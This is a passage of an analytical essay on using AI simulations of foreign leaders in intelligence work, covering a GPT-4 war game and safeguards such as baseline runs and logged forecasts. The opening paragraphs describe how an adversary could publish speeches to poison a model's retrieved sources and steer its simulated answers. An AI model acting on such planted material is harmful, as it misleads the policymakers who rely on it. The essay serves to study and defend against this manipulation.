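An adversary could deliberately manipulate the simulation. McMahon predicted that leaders would add misleading material to their public record, and Chinese state media is already in training data, though probably not to mislead simulations. If foreign governments used a commercial model, Dravik's officials could write a likely persona prompt, ask the model how Dravik would respond to a convoy, and publish speeches and interviews until it gave the answer they wanted. They might want the simulated Dravik to fire, to deter the escort, or to stand aside, to lure the ships into a trap. They could never be sure this had worked, because they couldn't see what classified material an agency had added.

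Changing what a model learns in training is slow and uncertain, but if the simulation retrieves documents that match the question, a single interview on the right subject might be enough to change its answer. Evidence on how well existing propaganda influences chatbots is mixed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time. A later academic test found a rate of only about 5%, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered. The lower rate is less reassuring for leader simulations than for most uses, because reliable sources also have little on the private intentions of a closed country's leader.

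### Human red teams make mistakes too

Supporters of simulation can fairly reply that people playing the adversary also mislead policymakers. Kent described an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff that included former Communists. The staff soon produced impeccable Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, but Kent thought Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored them. The staff's error was closer to caricaturing the Soviet leaders than to mirror-imaging.

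*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a more recent example, a Taiwan game held in December 2023 by the institute that later ran the Arctic war game. A team of people and a GPT-4 system each played a committee of senior American security officials, and both faced the same crisis after a US destroyer broke down in the Taiwan Strait. Institute staff played China against each committee separately.

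The human committee threatened force, imposed wide sanctions and sent escorts through a Chinese blockade, and China backed down. GPT-4 mostly tried to calm things down, and China attacked the Taiwanese islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion. Americans made both of China's decisions, and Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that mirror-imaging may have affected them. The players may have shown only that Americans expect firmness to work. They had also not been fully separated from the human committee's discussions, and one game without a control group can't support a general lesson. A policymaker who heard only the result could have drawn the dangerous conclusion that firmness deters Xi Jinping and caution invites attack.

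The game also gives a reason to keep using models. GPT-4's output included evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a public communications campaign, none of which the human committee had considered. Committee members said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had raised them. The ideas were for the committee's own side, so members could judge them on their merits without relying on the model's account of China.

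A human red team deserves no automatic trust, but its mistakes are easier to investigate than a model's. Someone can ask the people who played China why they backed down, and Smith could identify the weak assumption made in 1962 because Kent had written out his reasoning. A model will also give reasons if asked, but they may not be what produced its answer.

### Which safeguards would help

The analyst would do well to replay the crisis with an unnamed president before she treats the answer as evidence. If that president also lets the convoy through in 17 of 20 runs, she has learned almost nothing about Dravik. The check takes an afternoon and should be routine. A large difference between the two sets of runs would be worth reporting, but it could still come from a caricature of Dravik.

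Rival personas make it harder for planners to tune their options to one simulation. In 1962 analysts could have compared a simulated Khrushchev who expected an American attack with one who thought Washington would accept the missiles once they were ready. For the escort, planners would look for a version that avoids disaster against every plausible Dravik, even if another version looks better against the favoured persona. Kent would have objected, because he thought that listing what an adversary might do was of little use to planners. Smith notes that senior policymakers have increasingly asked for such alternatives since the 1990s. Kent's objection is also weaker when the decision is whether to gather more intelligence. A second simulated Khrushchev would not have proved that there were missiles in Cuba, but it would have been a good reason for another reconnaissance flight. The main limitation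 is that someone has to think of the right rival persona, and all the personas may share the errors of one model.

Sourcing rules can keep caveats attached to a simulation's results. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain their uncertainty and distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgements. If the directive were applied strictly, analysts would have to present a simulated leader as a method of unproven accuracy. They couldn't quote the simulated Dravik as though he were a source, or report a result from 18 of 20 runs as "very likely". The rule would be most useful if every summary had to include a fixed sentence stating how well the simulation had predicted past decisions. But the directive governs only what analysts write, so it offers little protection when a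 minister talks to the chatbot directly or repeats its answer in a meeting.

Logged forecasts counter the habit of explaining away contrary signals. Before the convoy sails, the analyst records the probability that Dravik will fire, the deadline, and the events that would make her reconsider, such as a call-up of reserves. If one of those events happens, she must review the forecast, even if the new evidence wouldn't settle the question alone. Kent's board generally reopened an estimate only for firm evidence of a significant change, and he thought the reports that arrived before the October photographs justified softer wording at most. An agreed list of warning signs would have triggered a review on weaker evidence. Scoring the forecasts later also shows how much to trust the simulation, but that takes years, and if the government cancels the escort, nobody learns whether Dravik would have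 fired.

The most thorough change is to stop asking for the leader's decision and split the work into tasks that people can check. Pozniak and Sania propose a written specification for each task. The specification for spotting signs of escalation would set out the scenario, the signals, how they might be distorted, and when the system should be unsure. Evaluators would then test whether the system raises false alarms, whether an adversary can fool it, and whether it preserves caveats. At each stage, responsibility would return to a named official. In the escort case, a model could list everyone who can influence Dravik, with a source for each, and flag reports about the navy or the budget. A list that included the finance minister might prompt someone to ask about the next debt payment.

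This removes the persuasive voice, but somebody still has to combine the pieces to judge what Dravik will do. In 1962 most of the pieces were sound, and checking them more carefully would not have exposed the mistaken assumption about what Khrushchev expected Americans to do.
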